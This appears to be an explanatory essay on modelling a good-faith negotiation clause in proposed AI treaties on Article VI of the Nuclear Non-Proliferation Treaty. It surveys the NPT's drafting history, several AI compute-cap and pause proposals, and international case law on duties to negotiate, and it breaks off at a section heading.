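# A duty on leading AI states to negotiate further restraint in good faith, modeled on Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

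## What is Article VI of the NPT, and why would anyone copy it for AI?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its Article VI, a single sentence, obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. This kind of provision, called a good-faith negotiation clause, commits states to negotiate further measures honestly without fixing those measures in advance. Some proposals for an artificial intelligence (AI) treaty include a clause that would require the leading AI states to keep negotiating further limits. These are the states whose companies or agencies build the most capable systems, at present the United States and China. No AI treaty with such a clause is in force, so how it would work for AI must be inferred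 from draft texts, case law and the nuclear record.

### The bargain

The NPT divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (the Soviet Union in 1968), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later becomes able to build a nuclear weapon. The treaty text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, five of which set out the bargain between the two classes.

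Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nobody is diverting their peaceful nuclear material into bombs, while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals.

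In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states get Articles IV and VI. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to share it. States can start to benefit from Article IV immediately, while Article VI is closer to a promise of a later benefit.

Article VI was needed partly because of the non-nuclear states' pride. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, points out how odd it is for a state to give up an option that others have already used and to accept heavier duties than theirs. Most of these states could not have built a bomb anyway. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, nonetheless found that they considered their renunciation meaningless unless the nuclear powers made a commitment too, and he called this a question of principle more than of security. There was strong resentment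 among US allies as well. Italy objected to "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, and the West German politician Franz Josef Strauss compared the treaty to Versailles.

Still, most of these governments thought a neighbor with a bomb would be worse than an unfair treaty. Harries argues that Article VI exists because too few states would have signed without some promise of disarmament, and that it is weak because most of them wanted the treaty badly enough to accept a vague promise.

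### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The words "Each of the Parties" place the duty on every party, including those with no weapons to give up. The duty can't weigh equally on all of them, because talks on nuclear disarmament make little sense without the states that own the weapons. Shaker records that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted the main responsibility was theirs. But in 1975, at the first review conference (a meeting, normally held every five years, where the parties assess the treaty), the nuclear-weapon states used the wording to argue that everybody was responsible for disarmament. In Shaker's view, the wording also gives non-nuclear-weapon states grounds to press for results and take part in the negotiations, which is why some of them disliked the strategic arms talks that the two superpowers held alone.

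The phrase **"pursue negotiations in good faith"** commits the parties to negotiate, but not to disarm or sign anything. Pursuing negotiations does mean more than attending once. Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, reads it as a duty to continue the talks diligently and sincerely.

Article VI calls for negotiations on **"effective measures"** but does not list any. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, uses declassified American documents to trace how the word "effective" was chosen. The United States wanted the article to mention verification. Soviet negotiators replied that mentioning it would arouse the suspicion of the states the article was supposed to please, and that everyone knew the United States would never accept a measure it could not verify. The State Department settled for "effective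 measures".

Lawyers have since argued over whether capping or trimming arsenals counts toward the duty in Article VI. Daniel Joyner, a specialist in non-proliferation law, holds that only steps aimed at complete elimination count. Roscini would accept lesser steps if they begin an honest process toward elimination, but not if they are meant to delay it. Roscini's reading seems to fit the text better, because Article VI lists ending the arms race separately from disarmament, and a freeze or a cap is the obvious way to end an arms race.

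Shaker and Roscini agree that the phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, so Article VI sets no date for nuclear disarmament.

Article VI also calls for negotiations on a treaty on **"general and complete disarmament"**, a Cold War phrase for abolishing weapons of mass destruction and scaling back conventional forces. According to Burr, policymakers in both Washington and Moscow thought such a treaty practically impossible to negotiate, so making nuclear disarmament wait for one would postpone it indefinitely. The NPT's preamble links the two, describing the elimination of nuclear arsenals as "pursuant to" a general treaty. American delegates in 1967 wanted that link because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. The final wording of Article VI leaves it out, and both Shaker and Roscini conclude that nuclear talks need not wait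 for general disarmament.

### How the wording came about, 1965 to 1968

Most of the drafting took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Each submitted a draft treaty in 1965. Both drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, the introduction that sets out a treaty's aims.

Eight members of the committee belonged to neither bloc, and they wanted more than a stated aim. India and Sweden proposed a package in which states would renounce nuclear weapons alongside a halt to making them, a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of bomb material, and security assurances. India wanted the halt to apply to every state, including the existing nuclear powers. Its delegate said that the UN's call for a step toward disarmament was not a "pious preambular platitude".

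The superpowers refused, with British support. They argued that governments had failed to agree on each of these measures separately, and that tying them to the NPT would only bring the same disputes into the treaty. Some American allies added that it was unfair to ask for a stronger commitment while China and France stayed away from disarmament talks. Shaker finds this second argument weak. The superpowers had signed both the 1963 partial test ban and their 1972 agreements on strategic arms without France or China.

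On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs presented identical drafts, with disarmament again in the preamble, as the Arms Control Association's *Unmet Promise* notes. Mexico made the decisive move on 19 September, when its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a separate article. Mexico had just hosted the talks that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* says its diplomats used that success as leverage in Geneva. Castañeda's article would have required only the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" toward specific agreements: a full test ban, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the elimination of the weapons and their delivery systems.

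Even this was only a promise to negotiate. Castañeda openly called it an "imperfect obligation" and told the committee that insisting on specific disarmament measures in the treaty amounted to opposing the treaty. Romania's stricter version would have obliged the nuclear-weapon states to adopt specific measures. If they had adopted none within five years, all the parties would have considered the situation and decided what to do.

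According to American records, the co-chairs then discussed Mexico's text. Adrian Fisher, the American negotiator, would have preferred a stronger preamble, but his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, saw no danger in an article, since the two sides would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway. Fisher thought a list of measures was pointless because Washington and Moscow could not agree on one. The American delegation also objected to the phrase "all speed" because other states might use it at a review conference to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their obligations. This is direct evidence that the Americans, at least, kept the wording vague on purpose, so that critics would have no clear standard to judge them by.

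The new draft that the co-chairs presented on 18 January 1968 dropped the list and the reference to speed, and extended the duty to all parties. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, complained that the obligations on the nuclear-weapon states had become considerably weaker. She also gave up the package, saying it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" for states to bind themselves to arrive at agreements. She asked only for the words "at an early date" and for the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". The State Department found this moderate and accepted it, mainly to line up votes among the non-aligned states, and both changes went into the joint draft of 11 March 1968. India never signed the treaty. Shaker judged that a number of the states that accepted the obligation did so lukewarmly, because it was the only solution the two superpowers would agree to.

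### Promising to try and promising to succeed

Suppose a tutor promises to teach a pupil every Tuesday until an exam. If she teaches every lesson and the pupil fails, she has still kept her promise. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, a duty to behave in a certain way whether or not the aim is reached. If she had promised that the pupil would pass, she would have an obligation of result, a duty to bring about a stated outcome, and the pupil's failure would breach it however well she taught. A tutor can also breach an obligation of conduct, by staying home on Tuesdays or by coming and reading the newspaper instead of teaching.

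Treaty law has a related distinction between agreeing to negotiate (*pactum de negotiando*) and agreeing to conclude a treaty (*pactum de contrahendo*). The NPT contains both. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The original parties had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states can claim only a negotiation under Article VI, which sets no deadline, names no agreement and contains no verb such as "conclude".

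Roscini infers from this contrast, and from the drafting history, that Article VI is only an agreement to negotiate. He adds the practical reason that no state can produce a disarmament treaty alone. The American official Gerard Smith, whom Shaker cites, similarly said that nobody could promise the outcome of talks whose nature and results were impossible to predict. In a 1996 advisory opinion (an authoritative but non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, read the article more demandingly, as a duty to achieve disarmament through negotiation.

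### Why borrow it for AI

Proposals for an AI treaty mostly focus on two kinds of limit. A training compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train one AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A collective pause is an agreed halt by several states to developing AI systems above a stated capability or scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for putting the mechanisms for such a pause in place early, and cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as one of its models. It says regulatory proposals often use 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, above which closer scrutiny begins.

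A clause like Article VI would appeal most clearly to a state that is behind in AI. Even if a cap formally applied to everyone, a state whose companies had already trained systems above it would keep those systems, along with the chips and the experience, unless the treaty provided otherwise. A state that was behind would be promising never to catch up, and its government would face roughly the complaint that Italy and West Germany made in 1967. If the leaders promised to keep negotiating tighter limits on themselves, that government could show its public that it had received something in exchange. The promise would require little of the leaders on the day they signed.

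A second reason to copy Article VI, which has less to do with fairness, is that nobody can write the later limits now. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the computation a capable system requires, so any fixed threshold would go out of date. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. States that don't know where the danger begins can still promise to keep negotiating about it. Smith's argument about unpredictable results applies to AI almost unchanged.

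When Scher describes the NPT, he names nuclear power (Article IV) as the compensation and does not cite Article VI. That half of the bargain looks harder to copy for AI because, as he says in the same talk, more powerful AI systems tend to be more dangerous, whereas people can tell a power station from a bomb fairly easily. If the leaders cannot safely share their most capable systems, they have less to offer up front, and the treaty depends more on their promise to negotiate further restraint. Scher's draft would depend less on that promise because it would ban large training runs for everyone, including the leaders, so their main sacrifice would come at the start. A treaty that let the leaders continue above a limit that others had to respect would depend on the promise far more, much as the NPT does.

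## Which AI treaty proposals contain such a promise, and what do they say?

Few AI treaty proposals contain such a promise. Among the better-known ones, only the draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023, clearly contains a good-faith negotiation clause copied from Article VI. The draft adds this clause to a ban that would apply at once. Most other proposals would impose immediate limits without such a promise. Others would have states agree on aims now and negotiate the limits later, which comes close to relying on a promise alone. Researchers and campaigners wrote all of these texts, and no government has signed one.

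### Immediate limits plus a promise

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* appeared on 1 November 2023 and in revised form in September 2025. Its main provision is a cap on training compute. Under Article II of the 2023 text, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone developing or using systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all domains) would be illegal however little compute they used.

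The promise to negotiate comes in Article IX, in wording that closely follows the NPT's.

| | Article VI of the NPT (1968) | Article IX of the AI draft (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | "Each of the Parties" | "Each State Party" |
| The duty | Negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" | The same |
| The current race | End the nuclear arms race "at an early date" | End an AI arms race, with no mention of time |
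| Future races | Not mentioned | Prevent them |
| End state | Nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament | None |
| Classes of states in the treaty as a whole | Two, with different duties | One, with the same duties for all |

The AI version loses little by omitting "at an early date." The phrase applies to only part of Article VI, and Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year, whereas NPT review conferences normally take place every five years. The parties would review how the whole treaty was working and discuss possible changes to the thresholds and other AI threats to global security. But the draft has no voting rule or amendment procedure, so a government that disliked a lower threshold could refuse to agree to it.

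Although the AI draft's promise to negotiate leaves out disarmament, the part of the NPT's Article VI that non-nuclear-weapon states care about most, Article II of the draft already requires something like it. It bans possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP, including ones companies have already built, so the leading AI states would have to give those up when the treaty took effect. The NPT's Article VI only requires the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate about giving up their weapons.

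Article IX also serves a different purpose from Article VI. Both clauses formally apply to every party, but Article VI is also part of what the non-nuclear-weapon states received in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Miotti and Wasil's ban is the same for everyone, so Article IX doesn't compensate any state. All the parties owe this duty to one another, and a small state could not complain, as non-nuclear-weapon states can, that it had kept its side of a bargain while others had yet to keep theirs.

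The draft defines "whistleblower" and "compute" but not "artificial intelligence arms race", so it is unclear what Article IX would add to the ban. The preamble mentions race dynamics between corporations as well as between countries. Article IX mentions neither, and a government could argue that private companies competing for customers are not in an arms race. That would be a large loophole, because companies build most of the leading systems.

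The most natural subjects for these negotiations are the kinds of competition that the ban would leave legal. For example, states would have to report large concentrations of AI chips but could keep accumulating them, so a state that later abandoned the treaty could move quickly. The draft also notes that better algorithms will make dangerous systems cheaper to train, but it doesn't restrict research on them. A state that took Article IX seriously would presumably raise both subjects, though the text doesn't require it to.

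The draft contains other good-faith duties, and some of them probably matter more than Article IX. Article V would commit states to negotiate a protocol that lets independent evaluators investigate inside their borders. The draft's own Article VI would commit them to negotiate the creation of an international agency to verify compliance. Article VII adds a duty to collaborate in good faith on spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world.

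Until those talks produced inspectors and an agency, the ban would depend largely on states reporting their own chips and on what they could learn about one another. The NPT is firmer on verification because it gave the non-nuclear-weapon states deadlines for concluding safeguards agreements with an agency that already existed. Miotti and Wasil propose a wider ban but leave most of its verification to an open-ended promise to negotiate. If the talks stalled, each state would have to decide whether to keep obeying the ban without being able to check that its rivals were doing the same. If the parties disagree about any of these duties, the draft offers only consultation and peaceful means of their own choosing.

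The agency would also make much of the decisions about further restraint, since it could adjust both thresholds. It could even lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. So the promise to negotiate matters most in the treaty's early years, before the agency exists.

### Immediate limits without a promise

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, borrows a good deal from the NPT but leaves out Article VI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley. They modeled the preamble on the NPT's and cite the NPT's first article as a precedent for their own first article, in which every party renounces the development of superintelligence.

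The limits would start immediately. Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a system, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, states would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities open to monitoring. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI training much more efficient. As a last resort, it would allow states to sabotage or attack facilities where somebody was trying to build superintelligence.

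None of the draft's fifteen articles obliges anyone to negotiate further restraint. The articles use the words "good faith" only in connection with whistleblowers. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the NPT's provisions on transfers, safeguards and review conferences as precedents, but not Article VI.

The draft creates an Executive Council instead of including a promise to negotiate further restraint. The council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could amend it by consensus. A technical body under the council would propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. All parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider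 but could reject.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. But the rule also makes the limits hard to tighten, because either country could veto a lower cap. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the council would have to cut the cap to about a ninth of its original value after two years just to keep capabilities level. The ban on research should slow this progress, but some may continue anyway, so the draft provides for regular tests of new models.

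If the United States or China vetoed such a cut, the agreement would not require it to continue negotiating. A good-faith negotiation clause would fit well here, because it would preserve the veto but oblige the state that used it to keep looking for a limit it could accept.

The clause would also be useful for a second reason, closer to those of 1968. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would outlaw them all. The MIRI draft would let their owners keep running them, mainly because many are freely downloadable and nobody could stop people from using them. Everyone could use the free models, but companies in the leading AI states would also keep their private ones, while newcomers could not legally train anything comparable. The draft offers other states supervised access to chips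 and protection from a common danger, but no commitment that the leaders will ever give up this advantage.

An appendix does include negotiations between the United States and China, as one stage in a hypothetical route to the agreement, leading up to the limits. For the period after the limits take effect, the proposal focuses more on the conditions for lifting them, such as a record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses those conditions directly. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same thresholds and still draws on Article I of the NPT. Other drafts from 2026 do not seem to have revived the Article VI promise either.

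Several other proposals leave later limits to an agency or a group of experts. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by every UN member and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. States would allow training of general systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. The rule would cover any system that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. For the longer term, PauseAI suggests considering limits on the publication of training algorithms and on progress in computer hardware. A good-faith clause could cover these further limits, but the proposal doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate them.

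Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation also starts with fixed limits. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the draft reserves development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibits it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They mention no duty to negotiate further. Miotti and Bilge later worked together on *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan starts with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models and leaves longer-term institutions to later phases. Like the treaty Miotti wrote with Wasil, it puts restraint first, and in outline it depends more on the moratorium than on any promise about what follows.

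Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty they call conditional because a pause would depend on what evaluators found. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test the models above it. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development stopped. This has a clear advantage over Article VI, since the finding would trigger a specific duty without a new agreement.

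It also relies heavily on the institutes. The UK's institute has stated that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, and if a test missed a danger, no halt would follow. Scholefield and colleagues note that the deepest tests may be possible only for an institute in the developer's own country. This creates a political difficulty, because American evaluators might have to halt American projects and Chinese evaluators Chinese ones, each knowing that the other country might not do the same. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

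Other proposals would build the tightening into the treaty. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for compute thresholds with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. Domestic law can do this fairly easily by assigning it to an official body. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves revisions of its 10^25 FLOP threshold to the EU's AI Office, as Scholefield and colleagues point out. States are usually more reluctant to let an international body tighten the rules on them. If the leading AI states refuse, a treaty's drafters may have to settle for a promise to negotiate.

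Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving one international project a monopoly on building AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The project would be modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat. If the monopoly worked, the members would have no race among themselves to negotiate about.

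### A promise with the limits still to come

No well-known AI proposal consists only of an Article VI promise. The closest are proposals for framework conventions, which are treaties that set out general obligations and leave the details to later agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention, in force since 1994, is an example. Its stated aim is to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and it sets up a conference of the parties that can adopt protocols.

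The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, applies the model to AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that it lists nine possible protocols, on subjects that include sharing AI's benefits and controlling its risks. It would prohibit development that posed an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety mechanisms existed. It defines this limit by level of risk and gives no figure in FLOP, so governments would still have to agree on which systems were too risky. Until they did, each could claim that its own systems were acceptable.

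Under a framework convention, as under Article VI, states sign before they know what they will eventually have to accept. A framework convention is better organized because it creates a permanent place to negotiate and a recognized form for the results. But it doesn't necessarily include a duty to negotiate in good faith, and a state could attend every conference while blocking every protocol. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favor this kind of treaty for AI, recommend listing the protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them. That would go further than Article VI, because the superpowers removed the list of measures when they rewrote Mexico's text.

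The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, focuses more on how a treaty gets written. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* argued that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define a treaty. It called for a constituent assembly of states, like those that created the American and Swiss federations, with extra weight for the most powerful countries. By 2026 the coalition had relaunched its program as private consultations on a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Either process might produce a first agreement, but a good-faith clause is meant to keep states negotiating after they have one.

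### Why the promise is so rare

Most people who write these drafts want to stop dangerous AI development soon, and a promise to negotiate about stopping would let the leading AI states continue in the meantime. Scher and colleagues reject the suggestion that states could wait and pause later. They argue that limits have to come first because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. If they are right, a promise in place of limits would achieve very little. But their argument doesn't explain why a treaty that already has limits would leave the promise out, since including it would add almost no burden and might help when the limits became outdated.

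A more likely explanation is that states haven't bargained over these texts, which were written by people who favor strict limits for everyone. Article VI exists because Mexico, one of the states that would have to give something up, pressed for it in 1967, and the superpowers wanted other countries to sign. If the United States and China ever proposed a treaty that preserved their lead in AI, other governments would have good reason to ask for a clause like Article VI.

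Whether smaller states got such a promise would depend on how much the United States and China needed their signatures. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two countries could bring in nearly all other states by using its influence, offering access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing economic sanctions. If that is correct, smaller states would have less leverage than Mexico had in 1967.

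## What does a promise to negotiate in good faith require in law?

A state that has promised to negotiate in good faith must start talks, persist with them, be open to changing its position and take account of the other side's interests. It doesn't have to reach an agreement, and it usually doesn't have to stop the activity under negotiation. Judges and arbitrators developed this standard over about a century, in cases including disputes over a railway, a mountain lake and the name of a country.

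### Talking without having to agree

The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931) concerned a railway line out of Vilna, now Vilnius, that was wrecked in the First World War. After a Polish general occupied the city in 1920, Lithuania, which also claimed it, refused to reopen its part of the line. In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that the two governments begin direct negotiations as soon as possible, and both accepted. Their talks in 1928 produced no agreement on the railway. Poland argued that Lithuania, by accepting the recommendation, had promised to reach an agreement and therefore had to open the line.

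The judges held that the two governments had to pursue negotiations as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements. But they added that "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement", so Lithuania could keep the line closed. Later courts have often repeated this sentence.

The phrase "as far as possible" doesn't help anyone decide whether a government gave up too early, however demanding it sounds. The Arbitral Tribunal's decision in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) is more useful. France wanted to dam a lake in the Pyrenees, send its water north to generate electricity, and return the same amount to the river before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that a treaty of 1866 required France to get Spain's consent.

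The tribunal refused to read a consent requirement into the treaty, because that would have given Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory. It said that states more often accept a weaker duty, under which they must first seek an agreement but may act without one if they fail to reach it.

The tribunal then listed ways to breach this weaker duty: breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. France had to do more than note Spain's complaints: it had to satisfy Spanish interests as far as its own allowed, and show that it was genuinely trying to reconcile the two.

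France met this standard fairly easily. Its delegation had compared three schemes for the lake, and Spain would have accepted either of the two that suited France less. France insisted on the third, which suited it best, and the tribunal still ruled in its favor. A government can therefore hold out for its preferred outcome if it has listened properly to the other side and offered it some protection.

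### What makes talks meaningful

In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a line at equal distance from the coasts, which would have left West Germany with a small share because its coast curves inward. The International Court of Justice held that this method did not bind West Germany and told the three governments to negotiate a fair division. It said they had to make the negotiations "meaningful", which they would not be if a party insisted on its own position without considering any change to it (paragraph 85).

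The word "contemplating" allows a government to consider a change and reject it. The test therefore depends largely on what its officials were really prepared to do, which outsiders can rarely see.

The *Aminoil* arbitration of 1982 set a slightly higher standard. Kuwait had ended the concession of an American oil company, Aminoil, after talks about higher payments failed. The arbitrators said that parties with a duty to negotiate should keep the talks going for a period that suits the circumstances, stay aware of each other's interests and persevere in looking for an acceptable compromise. This requires more than being willing to hear a compromise. But the dispute was between a state and a company, so a court might give the award less weight in a dispute between two governments.

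The fullest statement of the standard is in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Application of the Interim Accord* (2011). Greece objected when its northern neighbor, now North Macedonia, called itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In 1995 the two countries agreed to keep negotiating about the name under UN auspices. In 2008 Greece objected to its neighbor's admission to NATO, and the neighbor sued Greece at the Court.

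Greece replied that North Macedonia had broken its promise to negotiate. It said North Macedonia had kept using the disputed name, had persuaded other states to recognize it under that name, and had tried to limit the talks to what the two countries would call it in dealings with each other. Greece said all this deprived the negotiations of their purpose.

The judges rejected the argument. They said that sixteen years without an agreement did not prove a breach, because good faith cannot be measured by the result, and they looked at how the two governments had behaved. Inflexible public statements by politicians on both sides worried them. But the UN mediator had put forward a range of proposals and thought the two sides were negotiating in earnest. North Macedonia had been willing to hold a referendum on one compromise, "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)", which Greece turned down. Greece had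 also softened its position, agreeing in 2007 that a compound name could include the word "Macedonia".

The 1995 accord did not contain the words "good faith". The judges said the duty of good faith was implicit, because the law of treaties already requires states to perform every treaty in good faith. A government would therefore gain little by keeping the phrase out of an AI treaty if the treaty still obliged it to negotiate.

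### Willingness to talk is not a promise

These requirements apply only to states that have a duty to negotiate. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and the two countries have discussed Bolivia's access to the Pacific on and off ever since. In 1975 Chile offered to discuss trading a strip of land north of the port of Arica for an equal area of Bolivian territory. The plan needed Peru's agreement, but Peru made a counter-proposal that neither side accepted, and the talks collapsed in 1978. Bolivia later asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Chile had a duty to negotiate, and it lost (*Obligation to Negotiate Access*, 2018).

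The judges began from the principle that states are free to start negotiations and to end them. A duty to negotiate exists only if the evidence shows that the parties intended to be legally bound. Chile had said it was willing "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal", and one of its presidents had spoken of an "unchanging purpose" of studying the problem. The judges read these as statements of willingness that did not commit Chile to anything.

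Bolivia had several other arguments, and their failure shows how little there is to rely on without a clear promise:

- **Expectations.** Bolivia said that Chile's statements had led it to expect a solution. The judges found no general rule of international law that turns such expectations into duties.
- **Reliance.** A state can sometimes hold another to a statement if it relied on that statement and suffered for it, which lawyers call estoppel. The judges found that Bolivia had not shown this. They also said that Chile's willingness to negotiate did not amount to an obligation.
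- **The UN Charter.** The Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully, but it lists negotiation as one method among several and leaves the choice to them.
- **Resolutions.** The Organization of American States had adopted eleven resolutions on the issue. These only recommended talks, and Chile did not accept a duty by joining the consensus on some of them.
- **The whole record.** Bolivia argued that a century of dealings could create a duty even if no single act did. The judges replied that adding up acts that created no duty did not produce one.

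The ruling on resolutions is hard to reconcile with the railway case, where the judges treated Lithuania and Poland as bound after they accepted a recommendation. The best explanation is probably that both countries had accepted a specific request addressed to them, during a dispute that Lithuania had brought before the League. Still, the 2018 ruling is more recent and more cautious, and a government's lawyers would cite it. Under its reasoning, American and Chinese leaders could probably announce after a summit that they were ready to discuss limits on AI without obliging either country to do so.

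States can also agree to do more than the usual duty requires. The judges cited Article VI of the NPT as an example of a promise to achieve a precise result, following the Court's disputed 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

### Can a state go ahead while the talks continue?

A standstill is a duty not to expand the disputed activity while negotiations about it continue. This is often what matters most to the weaker party, because the stronger party loses little by dragging out the talks if it can keep building during them.

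As a general rule, a dispute does not oblige a state to suspend its activities unless the state has committed to doing so. The Arbitral Tribunal in the Lake Lanoux case held this, and it thought such commitments were normal because talks go better when each side shows some restraint.

In 1949 France and Spain set up a commission of engineers and agreed to leave Lake Lanoux as it was until both governments decided otherwise. Spain argued years later that this standstill still bound France. But the commission had met once in 1949 and then gone dormant, and a further meeting in 1955 achieved nothing. The tribunal concluded that the standstill was tied to the commission's work and had ended with it. If the standstill had lasted until both governments agreed to end it, Spain would have had a veto over changes to the lake, and the tribunal was not willing to presume that France had given it one.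 When the two countries set up a new commission in November 1955, France said that it would be free to act again if there was no result within three months.

Spain also complained that the dam would give France the physical power to cut off Spain's water, a fear that rivals in a technology race would recognize. The tribunal rejected this complaint because it found no rule against a state acquiring the means to harm a neighbor, even seriously, when using them that way would break its promises.

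#### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The main case in which a court enforced a standstill is *Pulp Mills*, which the International Court of Justice (2010) decided between Argentina and Uruguay. The two countries signed a treaty in 1975, the Statute of the River Uruguay, on how to manage the river they share. Under the Statute, a state planning a large project must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to make a preliminary assessment. If the project might cause significant damage, the state must notify its neighbor, which has 180 days to respond. If the neighbor objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either can go to court.

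Uruguay approved two large pulp mills on its bank without following these steps. It issued the initial environmental permit for the first in October 2003 and for the second in February 2005. In May 2005 the two presidents agreed to set up a technical group, which the judges treated as the forum for the negotiations. The group met twelve times, and meanwhile Uruguay allowed construction of the second mill to continue and authorized a port for it.

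Uruguay argued that it had allowed only preparatory work, such as the foundations, and that this did not prevent the talks from succeeding. The judges rejected this argument because the foundations were part of the mill. They said Uruguay could not build the mills or authorize anyone else to while the procedure was under way, because otherwise the negotiations "would no longer have any purpose". They therefore found that Uruguay had breached its duty to negotiate.

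The standstill ended with the negotiating period, on 3 February 2006. Argentina wanted it to last until the judges ruled on the dispute, another four years, but the judges found no such rule in the Statute. After that date, Uruguay could build "at its own risk", meaning it would bear the consequences if the mill later turned out to break the Statute's rules on protecting the river.

Uruguay lost very little in practice. The mill had been producing pulp since November 2007, well before the judgment (Payne 2010). The International Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), records that Uruguay had not broken its environmental duties by authorizing the mill and letting it start work. Gilas explains that the judges considered their finding of a procedural breach to be sufficient satisfaction for Argentina.

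#### How much depends on that treaty

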